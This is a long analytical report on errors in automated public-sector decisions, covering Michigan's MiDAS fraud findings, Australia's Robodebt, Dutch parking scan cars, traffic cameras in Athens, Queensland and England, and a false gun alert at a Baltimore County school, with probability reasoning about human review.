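A claimant's silence is weak evidence of fraud, because letters go to old addresses and people stop reading an agency's emails once they have a job. Suppose 60 per cent of fraudulent claimants and 40 per cent of honest ones fail to reply. Silence then raises the probability that a flagged claimant is fraudulent from 15.4 to only 21 per cent. *Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights*, a later question-and-answer document from the U.S. Department of Labor, allows a state to stop payments to someone who ignores a request,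 if the state gave a proper warning and enough time to respond, but does not allow it to treat the silence as proof that earlier payments were wrong.

**A temporary hold** is the hardest step to judge, because a few days without money can do real harm, while money paid to a thief using a stolen identity may be impossible to recover. The department's guidance is also in some tension with itself. Its 2015 letter prohibits states from suspending or delaying payment on a new-hire hit until the claimant has had a chance to respond and the state has made a determination. Its later answers allow a short stop, but the state must decide or pay by the end of the week after the one in which it detected the issue. A state that receives a hit on a Tuesday has until Friday of the following week, ten days later.

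The deadline protects claimants from an overloaded office, because a claimant gets paid if nobody reads the file in time. An agency that used a score to trigger holds could adopt the same default, and hold only claims that score well above the level that puts a claim in the queue.

A score alone cannot justify a final sanction. The U.S. Department of Labor says a state must verify a hit with a different source, such as the employer or the claimant, and that a match with a second database is not enough. This rule applies the independence condition, since two databases may contain the same mistaken entry from the same payroll office.

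The department makes a limited exception for findings of overpayment without fraud. A state may issue such a finding without further staff action if the claimant had proper notice and did not reply, and if the employer or another party has supplied enough information to establish the overpayment and its amount for the week in question. Staff must make every finding of fraud, because fraud usually requires a judgement about credibility and intent.

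Fraud also requires intent, so it is less likely than an overpayment. Suppose the evidence makes it 90 per cent likely that a claimant was overpaid, and 30 per cent of people with similar overpayments intended to deceive. The probability of fraud is then 27 per cent. A system that treats every overpayment as fraud would be wrong about most of these claimants, even though most of them were overpaid.

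### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS that could take a case from the first discrepancy to the final penalty. MiDAS followed "logic trees", fixed sequences of rules that the agency had supplied, so it was simpler than a classifier. *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants, describes the process in detail.

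When MiDAS found a discrepancy between an employer's wage records and a person's claim, it sent the person a questionnaire. Those who used the online system had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14. If they missed the deadline, the system recorded a finding that they had intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers also triggered a fraud finding, even when the claimant indicated that the false information was unintentional. MiDAS then issued a demand for repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpaid amount. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, MiDAS could intercept their tax refunds, and wage garnishment could follow.

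Patti Jo Cahoo, the first named plaintiff, had stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account the following May, but she says she didn't know about it. She didn't answer, and a year later the agency found on that basis that she had committed fraud. It demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting the agency's emails and leaving its letters unread because she was no longer seeking benefits. That may have been careless, but plenty of honest people would do the same, so her failure to answer was very weak evidence of fraud.

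Cahoo's case was not fully automatic, since an examiner had opened it. The court thought this made little difference, because the agency's logic trees required a fraud finding after an unanswered questionnaire, whether a person or the computer applied them. In another plaintiff's case, an agency witness believed that an examiner had made the findings, but the file contained the word "batch", which marked automatic changes, and the steps took place within seconds of one another, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

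A consulting firm, CSG, had proposed a less automatic process in which the software would recommend a decision and an examiner would review it. An examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval, but one who agreed would not, so even this process would have made it easier to confirm a wrong finding than to correct it. CSG also advised the agency to make clear that the questionnaire was mandatory. The agency's new form contained no warning that failing to answer would lead to a fraud finding.

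People inside the agency disagreed about whether anything was wrong. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, testified that he had recommended against the fraud logic trees and that nobody had acted on his advice, according to a later ruling in the same case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Another manager testified that he and Geskey had investigated an alleged tendency to treat all overpayments as fraud and had not found one. The director had the automatic findings switched off around August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. When a federal official warned her the next month that an automated system may not determine fraud, she replied that her staff had found no such limit in the federal manuals. Michigan later outlawed fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

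### Comparing the computer's findings with the staff's

MiDAS is best known for its 93 per cent error rate. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the figure when the state had reviewed only some of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the underlying count, 20,965 reversals in 22,427 cases, and says the agency did the review with the Labor Department. Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) attributes the review to the state's Auditor General, probably by mistake, since the agency also described the review as its own.

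Later reviews covered more cases and separated those that the computer had decided from those in which staff had taken part.

| Cases reviewed | Number | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer, first review (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Decided by computer, final count (August 2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some staff involvement, interim count (May 2017) | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Referred to an investigator, final count (August 2017) | 22,589 | 44% |

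The final figures come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). They are false discovery rates, based on the agency's review of its own decisions. The rate was about half as high when a person was involved. Human involvement may have helped, but the cases were not randomly assigned, and those that went to an investigator may have differed from the start. The final count also leaves out 4,955 cases that people had already resolved through appeals.

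The two groups differed in another important way. The agency explained in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) that the staff cases had involved contact with the claimant as well as work by its employees. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from what claimants told the agency rather than from the reviewers' judgement. An agency that adds a reviewer but does not contact claimants should not expect the same benefit.

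It is more troubling that the agency reversed 44 per cent of findings even after staff had been involved. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which contains the interim count, attributes 72 per cent of the reversals to the agency's averaging of a person's wages over a whole quarter, as if someone who earned them in five weeks had worked for all thirteen. The Labor Department later disallowed this method. Staff who followed agency policy could have examined such a file carefully and reached the same wrong answer as the computer.

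Reversals for all other reasons made up about 13 per cent of the staff cases reviewed. Most of these involved evidence that the original decision-maker did not have. In 15 per cent of reversals, the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information, and in another 7.5 per cent it received information after its decision. In 5 per cent, there had been no overpayment.

A reversal does not prove that the person was honest. The agency reversed the averaging cases unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and employers often failed to cooperate, so some real fraud probably went unpunished. The agency says that across both groups, most people whose findings it reversed had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. This supports the Labor Department's insistence that intent be judged separately.

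The number of victims is also less certain than many accounts suggest. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) says that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people. But in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim count, that was the number of people whose cases were under review, including those whose fraud findings it upheld. The final percentages imply roughly 44,000 reversed cases, but one person could have several. The financial harm was still large, and by August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

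### Robodebt and the averaged income

Australia made a similar mistake on a much larger scale. Its Robodebt scheme applied a fixed rule to tax records and had no classifier to estimate how likely each person was to owe a welfare debt. According to Services Australia, the agency that now runs the country's welfare payments, the scheme began as a pilot in early 2015 and continued in several versions until late 2019.

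Australia had already used the same kind of data more cautiously. barnoldlaw (2023), a law blog, quotes the royal commission's account of the older process. Each year the department manually reviewed about 20,000 files with mismatches, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer checked the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not settle the matter, the officer required the employer to provide more specific payment information. The department could raise a debt only after this review.

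Under Robodebt, the department could raise a debt from tax data that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed. Accounting Times' *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges* quotes the commission's finding that the department aimed to reduce, and preferably eliminate, human involvement on its side. *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, in the Australian legal magazine LSJ, describes letters that asked recipients to disprove the claim or pay.

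The averaging explains why so many people had to disprove claims that they had hidden income. Suppose a woman works for the first 13 fortnights of a year at A$2,000 each, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other 13. She reports no earnings while on benefits. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 per fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she claimed. The discrepancy comes entirely from the averaging, since her report and her tax record are both accurate.

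For people with irregular work, such a mismatch is roughly as likely when they report honestly as when they do not, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it is hardly evidence of a debt. It could still have justified asking for payslips, but people may no longer have them from several years earlier, and the employer was often better able to settle the question. Once people had to prove they owed nothing, someone who had lost a document could be held liable for a debt they did not owe.

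Australia's Robodebt scheme affected more than 440,000 people, and the government cancelled and refunded A$1.76 billion in debts, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that the agency design its processes with a primary emphasis on the people they serve. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

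### Fraud detection in 2026

American states have kept expanding automated fraud detection since MiDAS. In the National Academy of Social Insurance's *State Approaches to Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity* (2026), states report much wider use of fraud analytics, identity checks and shared databases since 2020. Michigan is now using AI to process applications for food aid, and the Daily Press reports that the state's experience with MiDAS has made people wary. The Century Foundation's *Can AI Improve America's Unemployment Safety Net?* compares AI to a power screwdriver, which helps a construction worker but does not replace one, and reports that experts advise states to introduce it carefully.

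The screwdriver comparison is a little too reassuring for fraud detection, because people try to evade it. States told the National Academy of Social Insurance that fraudsters change their methods as safeguards improve. Suppose they learn to avoid the classifier in the earlier example, so that it flags only 45 per cent of fraudulent claims while still flagging 5 per cent of honest ones. The likelihood ratio falls from 18 to 9, and the probability that a flagged claim is fraudulent falls from 15.4 to 8.3 per cent, but the alert looks the same to a caseworker.

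The people who remain easy to flag may also be the least dangerous. Gilman argues in a law review article on automated welfare fraud detection that organised criminal groups have committed more fraud as personal data has become easier to obtain, while the state's response has fallen disproportionately on vulnerable people. If that is right, a single threshold for all suspected fraud is a poor choice. A claim that appears to use a stolen identity could justify a short hold to confirm who is applying, while a mismatch in one person's wages would usually justify only a request for wage records from the missing weeks.

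## Checking fines from traffic and parking cameras

A person who checks camera fines usually has only what the camera recorded, whereas a benefits officer who doubts a fraud flag can phone the employer. How much the recording proves depends on the offence. A photograph can show a phone in a driver's hand, but it can't show that somebody failed to pay for parking, because the evidence for that is a missing entry in a database. It also may not show the speed limit posted when the car went past. A careful reviewer may therefore catch many errors for one offence and hardly any for another.

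### How a Dutch scan car issues a fine

At least 40 Dutch municipalities use scan cars, which photograph parked cars and their number plates while driving past. *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026), a study by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes the process in nine of them. The nine municipalities answered its survey around January 2025, and some have since changed their rules.

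The driver of the scan car switches the cameras on and off with paddles on the steering wheel, because they would otherwise pick up oncoming traffic too. Software reads each plate and looks it up in the National Parking Register, a database of permits and paid parking sessions. If the register has a valid entry, the system deletes the photographs immediately. If it doesn't, the plate and photographs go to a reviewer, who decides whether to issue a fine and clicks a button to issue it. The owner learns of the fine by post or through a government website, and can object to the municipality and then appeal to a court.

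In these steps, the software produces a label, "no parking right found", not an estimate of how suspicious a car looks. The label is usually correct about the register, but a car missing from the register isn't necessarily parked illegally. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, municipalities often mistake the accuracy of the plate reader for the accuracy of the whole process.

All nine municipalities have a person check the case before a fine goes out. Four do this entirely remotely, three send an officer to the car when the remote reviewer is unsure, and two always send an officer. (An appendix to the same study lists five remote municipalities and four that send an officer in unclear cases, so the split is approximate.)

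Remote reviewers work in a closed office. They see several photographs and the plate number, often with the colour and model of the car registered under that number and its history of parking or fines. Their employers set no time limit, but the Amsterdam broadcaster AT5, which the study cites, reports that they judge dozens of images a minute. Even at 24 a minute, reviewers would have only two and a half seconds for each image, although one case can include several images.

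### What the remote reviewer cannot see

An officer on foot can walk around a car, look through the windscreen and talk to anyone unloading it. A remote reviewer has only a few still pictures, taken as the camera passed. These may not show that the driver was loading, unloading or waiting for a passenger, any of which can make a fine wrong.

Disabled parking permits are a persistent problem. The Dutch permit is a paper card that belongs to a person rather than a car, so the register doesn't list it by default. The card lies behind the windscreen, where the scan car's photograph may not capture it. An app now lets holders link their permit to up to three number plates, but using it requires a digital identity and some confidence with computers.

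The remote reviewer does have one advantage, which is catching misread plates that an officer who only looked for a permit might miss. If a dent in a plate makes the software misread it, the fine goes to a stranger who may never have visited the street, and in a police system the same error can lead to a stop. The reviewer can catch the error in a second if the photograph shows a red van and the vehicle record lists a blue hatchback.

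Extra time helps reviewers little when the camera did not record the evidence they need. Suppose 10 of 100 flagged cars are loading legally, but the photographs show an open boot or a trolley for only 3 of them. A reviewer who rejects those 3 flags will still fine 7 drivers wrongly, however long she studies the photographs. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suspects that automation bias makes this worse, because reviewers may not notice that they have too little information to judge.

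The mixed form of review also has this weakness. It sends an officer only when the remote reviewer is in doubt, and a sharp photograph of a car with no visible permit gives no reason for doubt. As a result, officers check the cars in blurred photographs, but drivers are fined on the basis of clear, misleading ones without that check.

Sending an officer every time avoids this but costs more. One supplier says a scan car can check 1,200 cars an hour. At the study's average of 11 fines per 1,000 scans, that is about 13 fines an hour. If a visit takes ten minutes, each scan car would keep more than two officers busy, and wrong flags would add to their work. Some cars will have left before the officer arrives, including those of people who never paid. The study doesn't compare error rates between the three forms of review, so the benefit of a visit is plausible but unmeasured.

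### How many parking fines are wrong

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens estimates that Dutch scan cars make 250 to 375 million scans a year, which lead to 3 to 5 million fines. Municipalities cancel about 10 per cent of the fines after an objection. Since not everyone who is wrongly fined objects, the authority expects the true share of wrong fines to be higher.

The authority illustrates this with averages from the nine municipalities. Of every 1,000 scans, 11 lead to a fine, 2 of the fines lead to an objection, and the municipality upholds 1 objection. The authority assumes that 1 more fine is wrong but goes unchallenged. Two wrong fines among roughly 990 properly parked cars give a false positive rate of only 0.2 per cent. But the authority puts the false discovery rate, which is the share of fines that are wrong, at a serious 15 per cent. At 370 million scans a year, this would mean about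 750,000 wrong fines.

Two in eleven is actually 18 per cent. The study doesn't explain the difference, but it could come from rounding, because the example uses small whole numbers. Elsewhere the study gives a rate of about one fine per 75 scans, or 13.3 per 1,000. Two wrong fines would then be 15 per cent of the total.

The assumption about unchallenged fines matters more than the rounding, because half of the errors in the example come from it. If every wrongly fined owner objected, the false discovery rate would be 1 in 11, or 9 per cent. If two wrong fines went unchallenged instead of one, it would be 27 per cent. The only way to find out how many wrong fines go unchallenged is to investigate a sample of uncontested fines, as the authority recommends.

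Even the 10 per cent is not a firm minimum. In some municipalities, the count of upheld objections includes fines cancelled because of other circumstances. Other cases are borderline, such as a driver who paid for parking but mistyped her number plate. She might count as wrongly fined or as let off by the municipality.

The municipalities' data were too incomplete to compare how often scan cars and officers on foot make mistakes. The study still concludes that scan cars have sharply increased the share of wrong fines, but its survey doesn't support that claim. The survey does support the weaker claim that the number of wrong fines can grow even if the share stays the same, because a scan car checks far more cars.

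A person had approved every one of the fines described in DutchNews' *Technology gets parking fines wrong in one in 10 cases* (2026), although the headline attributes the errors to technology. The study doesn't report how many flags reviewers rejected, so the number of wrong flags they stopped is unknown. A municipality could ask its contractor for a count of rejected flags. The study reproduces a sample list of reporting requirements that includes the number of cases sent on for a visit and the number of visits that ended without a fine.

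A member of parliament asked whether such a high error rate made human review before each fine necessary. In June, the interior minister replied in *Onterechte parkeerboetes door scanauto's* (Heerma, 2026) that people already assessed the cases in the municipalities studied, and that human review therefore doesn't guarantee against mistakes. He left it to the municipalities to reduce the errors. He is right that human review guarantees nothing, but his answer treats all review as the same, even though a reviewer who walks to the car can find a card behind the windscreen that a two-second look at a photograph cannot reveal.

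### Stopping one mistake from causing many fines

A mistake in a parking register can lead to another wrong fine every time a scan car drives past. One Dutch resident reported a new number plate, but the municipality didn't record the change properly. The resident received nine wrong fines in a short time, and a wheel clamp. With a ticket under the windscreen wiper, the resident could have reported the problem on the first day. A posted notice takes days to arrive, and some owners get theirs only through the government website. The broadcaster NOS, which the study cites, found that people who receive the fine only online are twice as likely to get a payment reminder.

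A circuit breaker is an automatic limit that halts further sanctions against a person until someone has looked into the case. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens uses the term more loosely, for any automatic limit or alert. It counts five municipalities that have one and three that have none. Another described only a general intention to treat people humanely.

Some rules protect owners much more than others. Suppose a resident's permit has disappeared from the register, the car stays in one place, and a scan car passes once a day for 14 days. The table shows how many fines, at the maximum charge of €78.80 each, the resident could receive before a limit or an alert leads staff to look at the case.

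| Rule | Fines | Total charge |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic limit | 14 | €1,103 |
| One fine a day | 14 | €1,103 |
| Three fines in two weeks, then an investigation | 3 | €236 |
| Staff follow a set procedure from the third fine | 3 | €236 |
| One fine a day per location and five a day in total, with an alert when a permit holder gets three in a week | 3 | €236 |
| One fine, then three days without any, then contact with the owner if fines resume | 1 or 2 | €79 to €158 |

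The daily limit makes no difference here because it resets every morning, even if nobody has checked the fines. In the fifth row, the alert protects the resident. A visitor without a permit would be protected only by the two daily limits, and the authority points out that five fines a day can add up to fifteen in less than three days. It argues that municipalities should base the limit on how much harm an owner may suffer before somebody steps in.

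If reaching the limit of three fines in two weeks leads to an investigation, staff can resume the fines once they know that the register is right and the owner hasn't paid. Simply stopping the fines at that point would benefit people who never intend to pay.

Some errors disappear by themselves. A payment may be missing from the register because a system was down or updating when the scan car passed. Parking companies can therefore look up each car that appeared unpaid again at night, after delayed payments have been recorded. This would clear a driver whose payment was recorded late, but not the resident with the new number plate, whose record would still be wrong.

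An owner who objects may have to pay in the meantime. In January 2025, seven of the nine municipalities required this, although a few have since changed their rules. The known payment deadlines ranged from 14 to 30 days, compared with eight weeks for a Dutch traffic fine. One large city can clamp the car of an owner with more than five unpaid fines. If the owner doesn't pay all the fines plus €158 within 24 hours, the city tows the car for another €461. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calculates that such a debt could reach €1,000 within three weeks of the scans.

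The short deadlines exist because a Dutch parking fine is legally a late tax bill, and the law assumed that the owner owed the tax. If payment were suspended during an objection, some people might object only to gain time, but the municipality would still collect its money if the fine stood. Without a suspension, a wrongly fined owner who can't pay may lose the use of a car.

Owners also need to know what to object to. None of the nine municipalities mentioned the scan car in its notices, and only one told owners they could see the photographs if they objected.

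### Phones and seatbelts in Athens and Queensland

Since September 2025, Rotterdam has been testing scan cars that also detect vehicles parked on the pavement. The picture shows the offence, so the reviewer can check it as well as a register. The same is true of cameras that detect phones and seatbelts, and the Athens pilot gives an idea of what people can catch when they can see the evidence.

Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts* notes that the figures for rejected flags in Athens come from a leak. Of the 5,100 rejections, 3,800 were the average-speed cases that had no basis in Greek law. The cars may well have been speeding. Checking the photographs more carefully would not have revealed the legal problem, but a lawyer could have found it before anyone switched the function on.

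The other 1,300 rejections were for phones, seatbelts and similar offences, and these do provide evidence about detection. The software mistook dark objects for phones and misread drivers who were vaping or changing gear. Dark shirts hid the seatbelt strap. In several cases, the system flagged an unbelted passenger in an empty seat. A person can see most of these errors at a glance, and the officers evidently did. But nobody has published a second check of the 400 flags they upheld, so the share of errors they caught is unknown.

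Carscoops also gives an approval rate of 3 per cent, which is too low because it divides the 400 approvals by all 13,000 flags, including 7,500 that nobody had reviewed. Officers approved 7 per cent of the flags they reviewed.

The official figures cover a later stage, when people object. The government accepted only 52 of 420 objections and cites this as evidence that the system is reliable. It accepted most of the 52 because of medical emergencies. A driver rushing to a hospital may have done what the camera recorded, so these cases are almost no help in estimating how often the software misreads a picture. Police sources told Ta Nea that it is not rare for the traffic police to recheck the video and find that it doesn't confirm the original flag.

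Looking more closely at a photograph doesn't help if it is too dark to show the evidence. One driver, who faced a €350 fine and the loss of his licence for a month, insisted that he had been wearing his seatbelt. According to Ta Nea, he said that the photograph should have shown the belt, but that two-thirds of the image was dark. Nobody can tell from this whether he wore it. If a worn belt would have been invisible in that light, its absence from the photograph has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and the reviewer should reject the flag.

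Reviewers also need more than one image to check some flags. The Athens cameras log every car that enters a bus or emergency lane, so a driver who pulls over for an ambulance looks the same as one jumping the queue. A few seconds of video from before and after could show the difference.

Official figures cover two rounds of review of cases from Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras. The state revenue office issued 114,000 fines in 2024 from the 137,000 cases that the contractor's staff had approved and passed on. It seems to have dropped about 23,000, or one in six, although some may still have been open at the end of the year. The office may have caught mistakes by the first reviewers or applied a stricter standard, but either way it did more than repeat their review.

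These totals can't show how many of the 114,000 fines were wrong. Avinash Singh, an Australian traffic lawyer, told WhichCar that he had seen cameras flag glasses cases and battery packs as phones, and that the number of errors is more worrying if people really check the pictures. Singh earns his living from contested fines, so he sees the errors and few of the correct decisions. He also complained that drivers can't verify how thorough the review is. The published counts record what reviewers decided, but not how long they looked or what they saw.

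### When the photograph is right and the fine is wrong

In November 2026, the British government withdrew its approval for a type of speed camera used on English motorways and major roads. Electronic signs on these roads change the speed limit with the traffic, and the camera has to apply the limit shown. Primary Ignition's *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras in 22 police areas* (2026) summarises an independent review of what went wrong. The system sometimes failed to recognise rapid changes in the displayed limit, and 154 cameras wrongly recorded 2,650 drivers as speeding between 2021 and 2025.

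Two press accounts describe the fault differently, though in both the sign and the camera were out of sync. The trade magazine PHTM describes a delay of around ten seconds, during which a driver could see a 60 mph sign while the camera still applied the previous limit of 40. Motoring Research's *Speeding fines to be cancelled for thousands of drivers* reports that in many cases the cameras activated too soon after a change, leaving drivers no reasonable chance to react.

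A reviewer could study such a case at length without finding the error. The photograph shows the right car and a legible plate, and the measured speed of 58 mph is correct, but the speed limit is wrong. The image doesn't show this unless it includes the sign. The evidence of the error was in the log of what the sign displayed and in the memory of the driver, whom few people would believe.

A member of the public who had received a notice of prosecution had dashcam footage that showed the mismatch, and Avon and Somerset police alerted National Highways, the state-owned company that runs the roads, in January 2025. Tracy Westall writes in the Department for Transport's *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue* that the problem might otherwise have stayed undetected. According to the review, National Highways told its supplier on 17 October, almost nine months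 after the alert, to stop sending the variable-speed data to the police. Auto Express' *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* reports that the review counted ten missed opportunities to respond sooner.

The division of work was part of the problem. The police decide whether to prosecute, but they rely on National Highways for correct data. A police reviewer had no obvious reason to question the speed limit printed in the file, and National Highways, which knew what the signs had displayed, did not decide the cases.

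Ordinary spot checks would probably have missed the fault as well. PHTM reports more than six million activations on the affected roads over the same period, so about one in 2,260 was wrong. An audit of 1,000 random activations would have had roughly a one in three chance of including an error, and the auditor would have needed the sign's log to recognise it. A targeted check would have worked much better, with a computer comparing the two logs for every activation within, say, a minute of a change in the limit and passing the mismatches to a person.

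The same cameras may also have missed real offences. Auto Express mentions a programmed delay of 17.33 seconds between the sign and the camera, which could have let drivers speed unpunished just after the limit dropped. Those drivers would have had no reason to complain, and reviewers would have had no photograph to check.

The Home Office approved National Highways' fix, but joint testing then revealed a second possible fault. Primary Ignition's *Home Office revokes type approval for HADECS3X cameras after 2,650 wrongful activations* (2026) reports that the company put the probability of the circumstances behind this fault at no more than 0.1 per cent, and that there was no evidence it had affected any driver. Ministers still withdrew the cameras' type approval, which had made their data easier to use as evidence in court. They said they would not accept even a hypothetical risk of wrongful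 prosecutions.

That standard is far stricter than the Dutch one. In the Netherlands, an estimated tenth or more of the fines are wrong, and the minister leaves the matter to the municipalities. The two shares aren't directly comparable, because one counts activations and the other counts fines, and a speeding conviction can also put points on a driver's licence. But the British fault was in one respect worse than its rate suggests, because an English driver may have assumed that he misread the sign, whereas a Dutch owner who was unloading a van knows why the fine is wrong.

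The authorities offered refunds to the wrongly fined people they could identify, and police forces also helped others by cancelling tens of thousands of speed awareness courses, according to The Independent's *Speed camera error could see thousands of convictions scrapped*.

### A sequence of checks for a camera reviewer

One look at a photograph would not have caught all of these errors. The checks below start with questions that can end a case before anyone studies the photograph. Software can prepare several of the answers, but the reviewer needs to see them.

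1. Check that the rule applied. The detection method needs a legal basis, and the sign, the limit or the parking hours must have been in force at that moment. If a variable limit changed shortly before the photograph, compare the camera's log with the sign's.

2. Check that it is the right vehicle. Read the plate in the photograph yourself, then compare the colour and model with the vehicle record. Reject the flag if they don't match.

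3. Say what the picture shows before deciding whether it is an offence. For a phone, this means naming the object in the hand. For a seatbelt, make sure that somebody is in the seat and that a belt would be visible in that light. If you can't tell, reject the flag.

4. Think of a lawful explanation that would produce the same picture, such as loading, a disabled permit or an approaching ambulance. Look at the frames before and after. If the images can't settle a realistic possibility, send an officer while the car is still there, or ask the owner before issuing a fine.

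5. Repeat any database lookup after a delay, so that a late payment has time to appear.

6. Look at recent fines for the same plate. Several in one place within a few days may have a single cause. Hold the new one until someone has contacted the owner.

7. Record why you rejected a flag, and keep "no offence" separate from "picture unclear". Pass on reasons that recur to whoever runs the cameras.

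8. When a driver sends evidence that contradicts the camera, check whether the same fault could affect other people before closing the case. The dashcam footage from the M5 concerned one driver, and the search that eventually followed found about 2,650 wrong activations.

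## What police should check before acting on a live alert

A live alert concerns something that may be happening now, such as a gun in a school, a stolen car in traffic or a wanted person in a crowd, and it can bring armed officers within minutes. A driver who gets a wrong camera fine in the post has weeks to object, but a wrong live alert may put an innocent person in handcuffs before anyone hears their side. Unlike a remote reviewer of parking photographs, the officers can check the evidence in person by reading the number plate, looking at the object or asking for a name, though how much this helps depends on whether they do it before they act.

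### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting for a lift home with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. His football coach had given him a bag of Doritos. Omnilert, a system that searches video for objects that look like guns, flagged him in images from a nearby camera.

The company's staff saw the image first. According to the company's statement in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, the image closely resembled a gun, and the school district received it within seconds. The district's safety office then had to either validate the alert and call the police or cancel it. The dispatch time below comes from a lawsuit that the four students filed in November 2026. The other times come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint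 statement with the county police.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The district's head of school safety, its safety manager and a police school-safety facilitator review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because school hours are over |
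| 7:21 p.m. | Police send officers |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

CBS News' *Body camera video shows Baltimore County officers react after gun scare* describes officers surrounding the students with guns drawn, detaining all of them and searching one. According to the lawsuit, officers handcuffed and searched all four. The CBS report also gives the impression that the district cancelled the alert only after the search, but the official timeline shows that the district cancelled it 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

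The district's reviewers reached the right answer in about two minutes, but the armed stop still happened. According to the Baltimore Banner, Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the principal had received the alert as a text message, followed its link to the video and paused it to enlarge the student's hand. The inspector general thought that somebody zooming in on a phone screen could overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal said she had tried to contact the safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the school grounds.

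The students' lawyers judge the principal more harshly. Their complaint says she sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the organisations representing them. That is compatible with the inspector general's account, but one of the lawyers, Lon Engel, says in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that she overrode the cancellation, which suggests she knew about it. The inspector general's findings do not support that, though they rely partly on the principal's own account. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* notes that no court has ruled on the allegations.

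Some of the doubt about the alert disappeared each time somebody passed it on. At first, software had flagged an object that people still had to check. By the time officers arrived, they were responding to a suspicious person with a weapon, a description that left out the possibility that the object was a snack. Body camera footage shows an officer explaining to the students afterwards that the cameras "pick up on things that look like guns", which would have been more useful for the officers to know before they got out of their cars.

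The officers may also have had the picture. In *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, Kelleher quotes Len Kamdang of the Lawyers' Committee, who says all the officers had photographs of one of the boys holding the bag. According to the lawsuit, they did not review the picture before drawing their guns.

### How much the alert was worth

According to the complaint, the alert carried a confidence rating of 90 per cent. That rating, like a fraud score of 0.9, is not necessarily the probability that the alert is right. The inspector general found that fewer than 1 per cent of the district's thousands of alerts since 2023 had required anyone to notify the police.

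WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit counts the other 99 per cent of alerts as false positives. This goes slightly beyond the finding, because an alert about a realistic toy gun could be reasonable and still not need the police. But even if some of those alerts were reasonable, very few of the alerts that the district's staff see call for an armed response.

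The cancellation should have reduced the estimate much further. Suppose that 1 alert in 100 shows a real gun, and that reviewers cancel 99 per cent of the false alerts and 5 per cent of the real ones. Of 10,000 alerts, they would cancel 9,801 false ones and 5 real ones, so a cancelled alert would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of showing a gun.

The principal's screenshot added no new evidence, since the reviewers had already seen the same image. If a student had told her he saw a pistol, and such a report were 200 times as likely when there is a gun as when there isn't, the probability of a gun would have risen to about 9 per cent. Police need to know which kind of evidence they have been given, and they can find out by asking, "Has anyone seen a gun, or is this the picture from the camera?"

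### Getting a cancellation to the officers on their way

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Omnilert says it notified all of them when the district cancelled the alert. Several police employees therefore had the correction on their phones when the department sent officers to the school.

The district responded mainly by retraining administrators and telling them to contact the safety office directly if they have concerns. The inspector general also recommended training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and replacing text messages with the Omnilert app so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The app could keep a cancellation from going unseen behind an enlarged photograph. Training seems harder to rely on, since telling people to verify made no significant difference in Skitka's flight simulator.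 The inspector general could not confirm that the original training had taken place as described, because the district supplied no attendance logs.

The Lawyers' Committee proposes that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system, and that dispatchers check an alert's status before they send anyone. This seems the better remedy because it doesn't depend on a particular person reading a text. At Kenwood, the dispatcher would have seen at 7:21 that three people had cancelled a gun alert from the same school 15 minutes earlier. She could then have asked the school's officer whether he was reporting anything new.

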